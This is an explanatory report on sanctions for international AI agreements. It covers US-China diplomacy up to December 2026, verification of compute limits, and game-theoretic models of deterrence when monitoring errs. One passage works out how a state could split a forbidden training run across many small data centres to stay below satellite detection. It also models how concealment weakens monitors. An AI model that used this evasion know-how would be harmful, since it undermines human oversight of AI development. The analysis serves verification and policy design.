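# Sanctions for AI agreements when monitoring makes mistakes

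## What an AI agreement would limit, how monitoring errs and what a sanction is

An international agreement on AI development would require states to keep development of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI, within set limits. People propose such agreements mainly because they fear that these systems could cause a catastrophe and doubt that any state will hold back while its rivals continue. A state that signs gives up something valuable, and it has a reason to cheat if it thinks nobody will notice. The members therefore need to monitor one another and have some idea of what to do when they find something suspicious.

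Responses to a reported violation are hard to design because monitoring makes mistakes. A mild response may leave cheating worthwhile, but if the report is false, a harsh one punishes a state that kept its word and may drive it out of the agreement. How severe the response should be, and whether it should extend beyond AI to trade and other dealings, depends a good deal on what the agreement limits and how well outsiders can observe it.

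### The diplomatic position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no agreement between states limits frontier AI. The United States and China, the two leading countries in the field, have so far only held talks and agreed to open a channel for emergencies.

The US and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, describes that as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then, and adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

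At a summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November dialogue, in Shenzhen, to cover testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

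The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The public knows of it from a television interview with Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). President Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of their content or timing.

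The governance scholar Robert Trager sees little hope, for now, of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development (Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December). Nobody has yet had to enforce a limit on frontier AI between states, so the evidence on sanctions must come from proposals, theory and agreements about other things.

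### What the proposals would limit

Most proposals start with compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it takes. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia.

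*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four name a compute threshold. The strictest, a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, as well as any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Another would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The other two would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the strictest limit, and require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP.

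An agreement could also cap the number of chips factories produce, forbid some kinds of research, or require safety practices such as testing. Chip production, research and testing each leave different kinds of evidence.

| Object of the limit | What monitors could observe |
| --- | --- |
| Number and location of chips | Factory output, sales records, chip registries, satellite images, electricity use, inspectors' counts |
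| Size of training runs | Data-centre logs, repeat runs of declared work on trusted machines, power draw, network traffic |
| Kinds of research | Where researchers work, interviews, whistleblowers |
| Safety practices | Tests of models, developers' written safety arguments, security audits, whistleblowers |

The proposals cover compute much more fully than research. Seven of the eight would send inspectors into data centres, but only two would track where AI researchers work, both with Scher as lead author.

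The emphasis on compute makes sense because chips are physical objects that need power and cooling, and very few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines it needs to do so. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, working from outside and without any treaty rights.

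Nothing comparable exists for safety. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a long survey of verification methods, say that an ideal agreement might allow development only with an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. They use compute thresholds as a stand-in because AI safety is too poorly understood. Someone who tests a foreign model must first establish, without learning the developer's secrets, that it is the model the developer actually uses. Then the tests have to measure the right thing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the survey, published in March 2026, says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

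Some safety commitments are easier to check than others, though. If a party promises to run a particular test, or to keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) inside a guarded building, there will be records and people who know whether it did. A promise that the model is safe is harder to check because the parties can disagree about what would count as a breach.

### False alarms and missed violations

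Monitors can raise a false alarm, by reporting a violation when a state complied, or they can miss a real violation. The probability of a false alarm in a given period is α. Monitors report a real violation with probability d and miss it with probability 1 − d.

A power meter on the cable that feeds a data centre can help detect AI training, but it can also lead to false alarms. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls in step. Inference normally has no such pattern, because the mix of requests keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector around this difference in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In tests on simulated power data, it caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute observations, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator did nothing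 to hide the training.

The meter registers any regular cycle, whatever its cause. If a company runs a permitted inference cluster that processes requests in steady batches, about one a second, the detector would score the cluster as training. The monitors would then report a violation even though the host state had done nothing wrong.

Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest data centre would set off the alarm about three times a day if each of the day's 288 five-minute windows counted separately. Kimpson and colleagues can reduce the rate to 0.1% per run by pooling a day of observations. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. One pooled test a day at each of them would still produce between two and nine false alarms a week, even if every state complied.

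Missed violations come mostly from small sites. Satellites can identify large data centres by their cooling equipment, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. An image classifier they cite found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A cluster of 100 H100s, far below this limit, fits inside a 12-metre container.

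A state could split a forbidden training run across twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each, or 100,000 chips in total. (Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of the modest clusters that could join in a large run.) Each site would draw about 5 megawatts and look unremarkable from above. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the twenty sites would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 10²⁷ in about nine and a half months, ignoring delays from slow links between them. One site alone would pass 10²⁴ in six days. A stricter limit on training is therefore harder to monitor, because smaller facilities can break it.

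How much this problem will grow is in dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting training runs to splitting bank deposits to stay under reporting limits. It notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, across sites on different continents. It also discusses a sceptical view that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists possible responses, such as capping the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, but concedes that a lower size cap would make monitoring more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, and this seems the better approach because a hidden site still needs a supply of chips. Tracking is less effective for chips already sold, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million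 of these may remain unaccounted for.

Monitors can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations, or the reverse. Most instruments produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score triggers an alarm. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for honest sites and one centred on 3 for secret training runs, both with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 75% of violations. Lowering the threshold to 1.28 catches 96% of violations but raises the false-alarm rate to 10%. Raising it to 3.09 cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but misses more than half of the violations.

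Only better evidence reduces both errors at once, because it moves the two curves apart. Kimpson and colleagues' detector already comes within 0.04 of the theoretical optimum in their simulations, so better analysis of the same meter readings would add little. A different alarm setting would not help the company with the steady batches either, because its scores lie among those of real training runs. Clearing that company takes another kind of evidence, such as logs or an inspector's visit.

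### What a sanction is

The verification literature mostly stops at detecting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis there and leave open what response should follow a violation and what would make it deter. Scher and Thiergart likewise put enforcement outside their scope. Some draft treaties contain sanctions clauses, but the technical work offers little help in judging them.

A sanction here means any burden that others impose on a state in response to a finding. Extra inspections are at the mild end. They do the least damage after a false alarm, because they burden the suspected state little and produce new evidence.

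Suspending benefits is a heavier sanction. The other members might withhold chips, cloud access or shared research, but only if the agreement provides such benefits. No AI agreement is in force, and the United States already restricts chip sales to China, though it allows some under licence. A threat to cut off chips would put pressure on China only if it expected to keep receiving those chips by complying.

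Trade restrictions are a broader measure. Trager's essay proposes a standards body that would certify compliant states and encourage trade in AI technology only among them. One of his models is the Financial Action Task Force, described in a Bulgarian summary, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. It puts states with weak money-laundering controls on grey and black lists, which leads banks to stop doing business with them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes that the United States threaten to severely restrict trade to get a deal on the pace of AI. A government could also use that threat to respond to a breach once a deal was signed.

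Besides restricting trade, a state can withdraw from the agreement or use force, such as sabotaging a data centre or launching a military strike on it. Withdrawal frees every party from its limits, so it also hurts the state that withdraws. A state cannot undo a strike if it later learns that the cluster was running inference.

Shutting down an illegal cluster is hard to place on this scale. It ends the violation, but a cheater that loses only the forbidden project is barely worse off than if it had never cheated.

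The size of a sanction and where it falls are separate choices. Suppose that states A and B have capped their training runs, and that B would gain 10 units, in whatever its government values, from a secret run above the cap. Monitors would catch the run half the time. A threatened loss of 10 would not deter B, because B would expect to lose only 5. If monitors never raised false alarms, the loss would have to exceed 20. It has to be larger when B risks being sanctioned even if it complies. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the figure is about 22, which is the gain divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate (10 / 0.45). This is the minimal sufficient sanction, the smallest that makes cheating unprofitable given the monitoring errors.

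A proportionate sanction is based on the harm to A instead. If the secret run harms A by 6 units, a matching penalty of 6 leaves B better off cheating. If it harms A by 60, a proportionate penalty could be nearly three times what is needed to deter B, and B would also bear the full penalty after a false alarm.

A sanction is linked when it imposes a loss in a different area from the violation. If B breaks a limit on compute, A could impose the 22-unit loss by cutting B's chip supply, which keeps the sanction within compute, or by placing tariffs on B's steel, which links AI to trade. Linkage can also occur within an AI agreement, as when A cuts B's compute allowance because B skipped promised safety tests. A linked sanction can be any size, and A may have little choice but to use one if the sanctions available within the same area are too small. For example, if the chips B receives under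 the agreement are worth only 15 units to B, cheating remains profitable even if A withholds all of them.

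## Models of a single decision to comply or cheat

State B stood to gain 10 units from a secret training run, and it had to face a loss of about 22 before the run was no longer worthwhile. That figure comes from a simple model in which a state decides once whether to comply or cheat by comparing the average results. Game theorists have studied such decisions since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections, as Avenhaus recounts in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004). Almost none of their work concerns AI, but the models have few inputs beyond a gain, a loss and two error rates, so the basic logic applies fairly well to compute limits.

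### The smallest sanction that deters

A state that complies can still lose F to a false alarm, which happens with probability α. Compliance therefore costs it αF on average. A state that cheats gains g and loses F with probability d, so it ends up with g − dF on average. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

−αF ≥ g − dF

Moving dF to the left-hand side gives the compliance condition:

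(d − α)F ≥ g

The smallest sanction that deters a state from cheating is therefore g / (d − α), where d − α is the extra risk of punishment that the state takes on by cheating.

It is therefore a mistake to judge monitors by their detection probability alone. US intelligence agencies did this in 1979, when they labelled any detection probability above 90% "high confidence". O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects that a monitor could score perfectly on this measure by declaring a violation every time. Its false-alarm rate would also be 100%, so d − α would be zero and no sanction, however large, would deter cheating.

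A sanction equal to the gain is therefore too small unless monitoring is perfect. A sanction equal to the harm deters cheating only if the harm is at least g / (d − α), which is 2.2 times the gain at B's error rates (d = 0.5, α = 0.05). If one state's lead is roughly the other's loss, the harm will be about as large as the gain, and a proportionate sanction will leave cheating profitable.

All this assumes that cheaters keep their gains even when monitors catch them. If the other members can stop a forbidden run before it finishes, B gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes (d − α)F ≥ (1 − d)g. The sanction that members must add to deter B then falls by half, from 22 to 11.

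### The largest sanction a member would accept

Raising F makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes membership less attractive, because honest members lose αF on average. Let v be what a compliant state gains from being inside the agreement rather than outside, before it counts wrongful sanctions. The participation condition is v ≥ αF, which caps the sanction at v / α. A workable sanction has to lie between the two limits:

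g / (d − α) ≤ F ≤ v / α

In August 2026, someone without formal training in game theory published a worked example of these limits for AI developers, using illustrative inputs. Membership is worth 0.48 to a developer and following the rules costs 0.20, so v is 0.28. A cheater avoids the 0.20, gains another 0.35 and spends 0.10 on concealment, so g is 0.45. If cheaters face a 50% chance of a sanction and honest developers face a 6% chance, the sanction has to be between 1.023 and 4.667.

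Nobody has estimated these inputs for a real agreement, and the range is sensitive to some of them. If the chance of a wrongful sanction rose to about 19%, the two limits would meet. The value of membership also depends on how much of the world's frontier AI capacity the agreement covers, which the example puts at 60%. At 30% coverage, the upper limit falls to 0.67, below the lower one. No sanction, however severe or mild, would then work until more developers joined or the monitoring improved.

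In general, a workable sanction exists only if d / α is at least 1 + g / v. An alarm therefore has to be several times more likely after cheating than after compliance, and the required ratio is higher when cheating is more tempting or membership is worth less.

### Rare and severe, or frequent and mild

Members can change d / α by moving the alarm threshold. If the bell curves are the same as before but cheating shifts the scores by 2 instead of 3, cheating is harder to detect. In this case, the compliance condition gives, for each threshold, the smallest sanction that deters cheating and the average loss it imposes on an honest party.

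| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate (α) | Detection probability (d) | Minimal sufficient sanction | Average cost to an honest party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 1.5g | 0.23g |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 2.1g | 0.05g |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 6.4g | 0.01g |

At a threshold of 3, monitors miss five out of six violations, so members have to threaten a loss of more than six times the gain from cheating. Honest parties still lose far less on average than at a threshold of 1, because the false alarm rate falls much faster than the required sanction grows. An honest party's average loss is g / (d / α − 1), and d / α rises from about 5 to 22 to 118 as the threshold goes from 1 to 3.

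On these numbers, members should punish rarely and severely. The economist Gary Becker made the best-known argument of this kind in 1968, about crime. He argued that catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, so a government can spend less on police and courts and still deter as much crime if it makes fewer arrests and imposes heavier fines. In an AI agreement, the benefit of punishing rarely and severely is fewer wrongful sanctions.

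Becker's argument depends on having a large enough sanction available. The chips that B receives under the agreement are worth 15 units to it, or 1.5 times its gain from cheating. If withholding them is the only sanction, only thresholds close to 1 will deter B, and an honest member will face false alarms in at least one period out of ten. Members that can impose only small sanctions therefore have to act on weak evidence. If the sanction is less than about 1.46 times that gain, no threshold will deter B. If the violation is a breakout, meaning a secret advance to win a decisive lead before others can respond, and it succeeds, there may also be nobody able to impose a large sanction.

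The deterrent effect of rare sanctions also depends on the far end of the bell curve, where monitors are likely to know least. Suppose a cheater hides part of its activity, so that cheating shifts the score by 1.5 rather than 2. At a threshold of 1, the minimal sufficient sanction rises from 1.5g to 1.9g. At a threshold of 3, it rises from 6.4g to about 15g, so a sanction that members had set at 6.4g would no longer deter cheating.

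Risk aversion seems to matter less than people might expect. A small chance of a ruinous sanction may well frighten an honest government more than a larger chance of a mild one, but it frightens a would-be cheater too, so the members could threaten a smaller sanction. F already measures the loss as the state feels it, and the two effects roughly cancel. Risk aversion matters more if different people decide whether to join and whether to cheat. A legislature that votes on joining may dwell on the worst case, while the officials who run a secret project assume that nobody will catch them.

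Escalation is a bigger problem. In the model, the sanctioned state does not retaliate. A real state that knows it is innocent may retaliate in kind against tariffs or a strike, and a harsher sanction probably makes this more likely. If every breach carries the same heavy penalty, a state that has already broken the rules also has no reason to stop at a small violation.

Most of the benefit of severity comes from the early increases. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 saves an honest party 0.18g per period and requires sanctions 0.6g larger. Raising it from 2 to 3 saves only another 0.04g and requires sanctions 4.3g larger still. Given the risks of concealment and escalation, the example supports requiring fairly strong evidence and threatening sanctions of a few times the gain. It gives much less support to a policy of almost never punishing, but doing so ruinously.

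### Why members may not want to punish

The analysis so far assumes that members carry out every sanction they threaten, but they may not want to. If the threat works and every state complies, every alarm is false, and the members can work this out. A sanction would then hurt an innocent state, and probably the states imposing it too, and its only use would be to keep future threats believable. But if the members prefer not to respond to the alarm, cheating becomes profitable again.

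A little cheating would not change this result much. If one state in a hundred cheats in a given period, only 18% of alarms would be real at a threshold of 2, compared with 54% at a threshold of 3. This is another reason to ask for strong evidence. Cheating may be this rare in practice, since *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of the textbook *Compliance Quantified*, reports compliance in the vast majority of cases.

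Inspection games model the decision to comply or cheat when inspections can make mistakes. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party may manipulate. In Avenhaus's (2004) arms control version, an inspector decides whether to verify and a state decides whether to comply. The state gains from a violation only if the inspector misses it, and a false alarm leaves both sides worse off.

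Avenhaus looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. If verification never raises false alarms and detects violations often enough, the state complies in equilibrium. With false alarms, certain compliance cannot be an equilibrium. An inspector who was sure of compliance would skip verification to avoid the false alarms, and the state would then cheat. Both sides end up acting at random, with the state cheating at a rate of

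1 / (1 + k × d / α)

where k is the inspector's benefit from catching a violation rather than missing it, divided by the cost to the inspector of a false alarm. If k is 10 and the error rates are those of the middle threshold in the table, the state cheats about 0.5% of the time.

The size of the sanction does not appear in that formula. Suppose B gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 2 to a false alarm, again at the middle threshold. If the sanction for a detected violation is 20, the inspector verifies 67% of the time. Raising the sanction to 40 reduces verification to 40% of the time, and B cheats exactly as often as before. The inspector only has to verify often enough to make B indifferent between complying and cheating, and a heavier sanction reduces the number of checks needed.

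This result suggests that severity alone may not deter cheating, but it depends on whether the inspector gains or loses by imposing the sanction. Avenhaus also models ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where a larger fine does reduce fare-dodging because the transport association keeps the fine and so has more reason to check. States that cut off chip sales or impose tariffs usually lose money by doing so, which makes them more like the arms inspector.

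Better monitoring technology, like heavier sanctions, can reduce how often states need to verify. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analysed agreements that no third party enforces and found that states use verification less often as it improves. Similarly, in Avenhaus's game with the sanction at 20, raising the detection probability from 50% to 80% cuts verification from 67% to 42% of the time.

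An AI agreement would probably rely on satellites and power meters that run all the time, so the members' real choice would be whether to act on an alarm. O'Neill models this choice directly. An observer always sees the evidence, does not know how strongly the other state wants to cheat, and decides whether to accuse it. In one example, the observer replaces a poor indicator with a better one:

| | Old indicator | Improved indicator |
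| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads "guilty" after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the other state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Observer's belief in guilt after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of an accusation after a "guilty" reading | 100% | 62% |

The improved indicator deters most of the cheating, so the observer is less sure whether a "guilty" reading is correct. O'Neill was answering officials in the Reagan administration who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. On this account, an alarm that leaves the members evenly divided may be a sign that deterrence is working. But a better indicator does not always reduce cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% because the better indicator's main strength is avoiding false alarms and the observer becomes more cautious about accusing.

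Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit in advance, which the literature calls inspector leadership. The inspector always verifies, and credibly announces how sensitive the alarm will be. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state still prefers to comply. The state then complies, and the inspector accepts the remaining false alarms. With commitment, the size of the sanction matters again, because a heavier sanction deters cheating at a lower false-alarm rate.

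The announcement is hard to make believable because, once an alarm has gone off, the members would still rather not punish a state that is probably innocent. A treaty could make some responses automatic, but no court can force a government to carry them out. Repeated dealings may give members a better reason to follow through, because skipping one response makes later threats less believable.

### When the culprit is uncertain

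Monitors may also know that somebody has cheated without knowing who. If smugglers moved chips through several countries to a hidden cluster, for example, the members could be confident that a violation had occurred but disagree about which government was behind it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks. In the model, a defender faces several possible attackers and receives a signal that can be a false alarm, miss an attack or point to the wrong attacker.

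Each attacker in the model strikes only if its gain exceeds the resulting increase in its chance of being retaliated against. This is the compliance condition with F set to 1. The defender wants to punish the guilty but is worse off if it hits an innocent state, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough that its target is guilty.

If one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, and North Korea's reputation made it a convenient state to hide behind. In an AI agreement, a member with a bad record could likewise draw suspicion away from others that cheat.

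Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because each remaining alarm is more convincing. Detecting more attacks also always strengthens it, provided that the newly detected attacks are attributed to the right culprit or that detection improves without affecting identification. Missing an attack completely is better for deterrence than detecting it and suspecting the wrong state, because misleading evidence makes the defender doubt its other evidence.

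Other improvements can backfire. In one of their examples, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the third of Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. A signal that used to prove Saudi guilt no longer does, so Iran stops acting on it and Saudi Arabia attacks more. The additional Saudi attacks make Iran less sure that Israel is responsible when it sees the signal that used to point to Israel. In the end both states attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

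Looking for too much certainty can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. In another example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that appears in a quarter of North Korean attacks and nowhere else. When an apparent attack lacks the snippet, American officials now think a false alarm is more likely. They retaliate in these cases a third of the time instead of two thirds, and North Korea attacks at 33% of its opportunities, up from 25%. Something similar could happen under an AI agreement if members came to expect a whistleblower for every real violation and ignored suspicious power readings when no one came forward.

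A defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, and in the model every attacker then attacks less. The defender commits to retaliating more after some signals, but it may retaliate less after ambiguous ones, because with fewer attacks a larger share of those signals are false alarms. It should direct the extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, which need not be the most aggressive. Drawing on this model, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, advise the US government to retaliate hard when the source of an attack is clear and to hold back when it is not.

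Their results on the choice of weapon give less support to mild sanctions. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive form of retaliation always improves deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it, because the defender may be tempted to use it whenever it has doubts. However, the attackers cannot hit back after retaliation, so the model leaves out the main danger of severe sanctions. It also includes nothing like an extra inspection, so the finding is a reason to be wary of token penalties but does not count against sending inspectors before deciding on a sanction.

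## Models of repeated dealings: how long and how hard to punish

States deal with one another for years, so a member of an AI agreement might comply to keep the others complying, and it might carry out a sanction because the agreement would otherwise stop working. If states dealt with one another only once, members would have little reason to carry out the sanctions they had threatened.

Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice period after period. The main result, the folk theorem, is that if players care enough about the future, fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation that would not happen in a single round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a general version. The discount factor, δ, measures how much players care about the future. At δ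 = 0.9, a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today. A low discount factor can reflect impatience or a belief that the relationship may soon end.

If all members could see what the others did, the threat of punishment would be enough to prevent cheating, and nobody would have to carry it out. Members could follow a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until a particular signal appears (here, somebody cheating) and then punishing. When monitoring makes mistakes, members who follow such a strategy end up punishing one another even though they all comply.

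### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms agree to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can secretly sell more, and the others see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

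In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this and start the price war anyway, because if low prices never led to one, each firm would gain by overproducing. Once the others are competing, no firm gains by limiting its own output.

Green and Porter think the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fits the model well. In their example, which uses figures close to Porter's estimates for the railways, firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average and then fight a price war for ten. These price wars hold the cartel together, though an outsider might take them for signs that it keeps collapsing.

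### How long a punishment has to be

The same logic applies to two states that limit their AI development. Suppose that restraint is worth c per period to each of them, and that after an alarm both drop their limits for T periods, earn nothing from the agreement, and then start again. If V is the value of the agreement to each state at the start of a cooperative period,

V = c + δ[(1 − α)V + αδᵀV]

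An alarm costs each state F = δ(1 − δᵀ)V, so the value can also be written as V = (c − αF) / (1 − δ). The compliance condition is still (d − α)F ≥ g, as in a single decision, but the sanction now consists of lost cooperation, so it can never exceed δV, the state's loss if the agreement ended for good.

Putting the minimal sufficient sanction, g / (d − α), into that limit gives

g(1 − δ) / δ ≤ c(d − α) − αg

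The left-hand side is always positive, so no punishment can work unless the right-hand side is positive too, which requires

d / α > 1 + g / c

This condition has the same form as the one for a single decision, except that the value of restraint replaces the value of membership. Very patient states need only slightly more than this condition requires, while less patient states need better monitoring.

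For example, let c and g both be 1, δ be 0.9 and d be 60%. Perfect compliance for ever, with no false alarms, would be worth 10 to each state.

| False-alarm rate (α) | Shortest suspension that deters cheating | Value of the agreement | Value if the first alarm ends it for good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3 periods | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 4 periods | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 8 periods | 4.9 | 3.6 |
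| 30% | None | – | – |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a permanent suspension is more than three times the sanction needed to deter cheating, and it makes the agreement worth 2 units less to each state than a three-period suspension does. A two-period suspension would reduce the agreement's value even less, but states would then gain by cheating. At 20%, the agreement is suspended more often than it is in force, because the states cooperate for five periods on average and then suspend the limits for eight. At 30%, an alarm is only twice as likely after cheating as after compliance, and no length of suspension deters cheating. The agreement already fails at about 24%, because these states are not perfectly patient.

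Impatience may be a bigger problem for AI agreements than for railways. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the threat of permanent suspension deters cheating only if a state's discount factor is at least two thirds. Suppose a state has a discount factor of 0.9 but also sees a 30% chance, each period, that somebody wins a decisive lead and the agreement stops mattering. Its effective discount factor is then 0.63, which is too low for the threat to work. A state that expects its own secret project to produce that lead has even less reason to worry about losing cooperation.

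### Stronger evidence or longer suspensions

When the error rates are fixed, the shortest suspension that deters cheating is best. If members can choose the alarm threshold, they can demand stronger evidence and punish for longer. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied this choice for cartels in 1986. According to a survey by Pearce, quoted in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), the best scheme responds to the latest evidence in one of only two ways, by starting the worst available equilibrium or restarting the best one. Punishing mildly on weaker evidence usually wastes more, because weaker evidence is worse at separating cheating from compliance.

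The table below uses the earlier bell curves for rare and frequent sanctions to illustrate the size of this effect. Cheating normally shifts the monitors' scores by 2, restraint and cheating are again worth 1 each, and δ is 0.9. The last column shows the results if a cheater hides part of its activity and shifts the scores by only 1.5.

| Alarm threshold | Suspension needed | Value of the agreement | Suspension needed with concealment |
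| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 periods | 7.2 | 4 periods |
| 2 | 3 periods | 9.5 | 6 periods |
| 3 | 12 periods | 9.9 | No length is enough |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 is an improvement with almost no drawback, since a three-period suspension is enough in both cases. Raising it to 3 quadruples the length of the suspension, adds only 0.4 to the value, and leaves the agreement with no defence against a cheater who is slightly better at hiding than the members assumed. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's argument implies a threshold slightly above 3 with a permanent suspension, which is correct if members know their error rates exactly. Members of an AI agreement would not, so a threshold near 2 with a suspension somewhat longer than three periods looks safer.

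### Punishing only the accused

In these examples both states lose whenever an alarm goes off. The firms in Green and Porter's model cannot avoid this, because they have no way to punish one suspect alone. States often could punish only the suspect, if monitoring showed which of them had probably cheated.

Suppose that it does, and that the accused state hands something of value F to the other, such as part of its compute allowance for the next period. An honest state then loses αF on average through false accusations against it and gains the same amount through false accusations against its partner. These cancel out, so the agreement is worth the full 10. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, where no joint suspension works, a transfer of 3.3 would deter cheating. Even if half of each transfer went to waste, the agreement would still be worth 5.

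Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can reach almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it, even when monitoring is noisy. Their central condition is that cheating by any one player must produce a different pattern of public evidence from cheating by any other, though the evidence can be weak.

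An AI agreement would meet this condition only for some violations. An odd power reading at a declared data centre can be traced to the state that hosts it, but a shortfall in the world's count of chips might not be traceable to any state. One-sided punishment is also hard on an innocent state, which has to keep to its own limits and pay while knowing that the accusation is false. In the model, it pays because the agreement is worth more to it than the transfer, but a real government might find that hard to explain at home.

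### What a neutral third party adds

States may also disagree about whether an alarm has gone off. Each has intelligence that the others cannot see, so a state could invent a suspicion to justify a sanction, or ignore one when acting on it would harm its interests. Park (2009) analyses this problem for trade in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*.

Two equally large countries have agreed to keep protection low. Each can raise protection with a visible tariff or with hidden barriers, and each receives a private, noisy signal about the other's hidden barriers. A country that gets a bad signal responds by imposing the tariff that suits it best. Everyone can see the tariff, so it also shows that a punishment has begun. A tariff war follows for a set time, and then both return to low protection.

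The difficulty is getting countries to be honest about the signals they see. The country that starts a punishment gains in the first period, because it has a tariff and its partner does not yet. If the tariff war that follows is too short, the country will claim to have seen a bad signal whenever it likes, and if the war is too long, it will ignore the bad signals it does see. The war's length must make the later loss exactly equal to the first-period gain, so the countries cannot choose the length that best deters hidden protection. Every punishment is then fairly long and costly, and the countries tolerate more hidden protection to avoid triggering one.

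Park then adds a third party modelled on the World Trade Organization (WTO). It cannot coerce anyone and sees only the signals the countries already had. It announces when a country should start a punishment. Since it gains nothing by lying, the countries no longer need a costly tariff war to keep accusations honest, and they can set punishments of any length.

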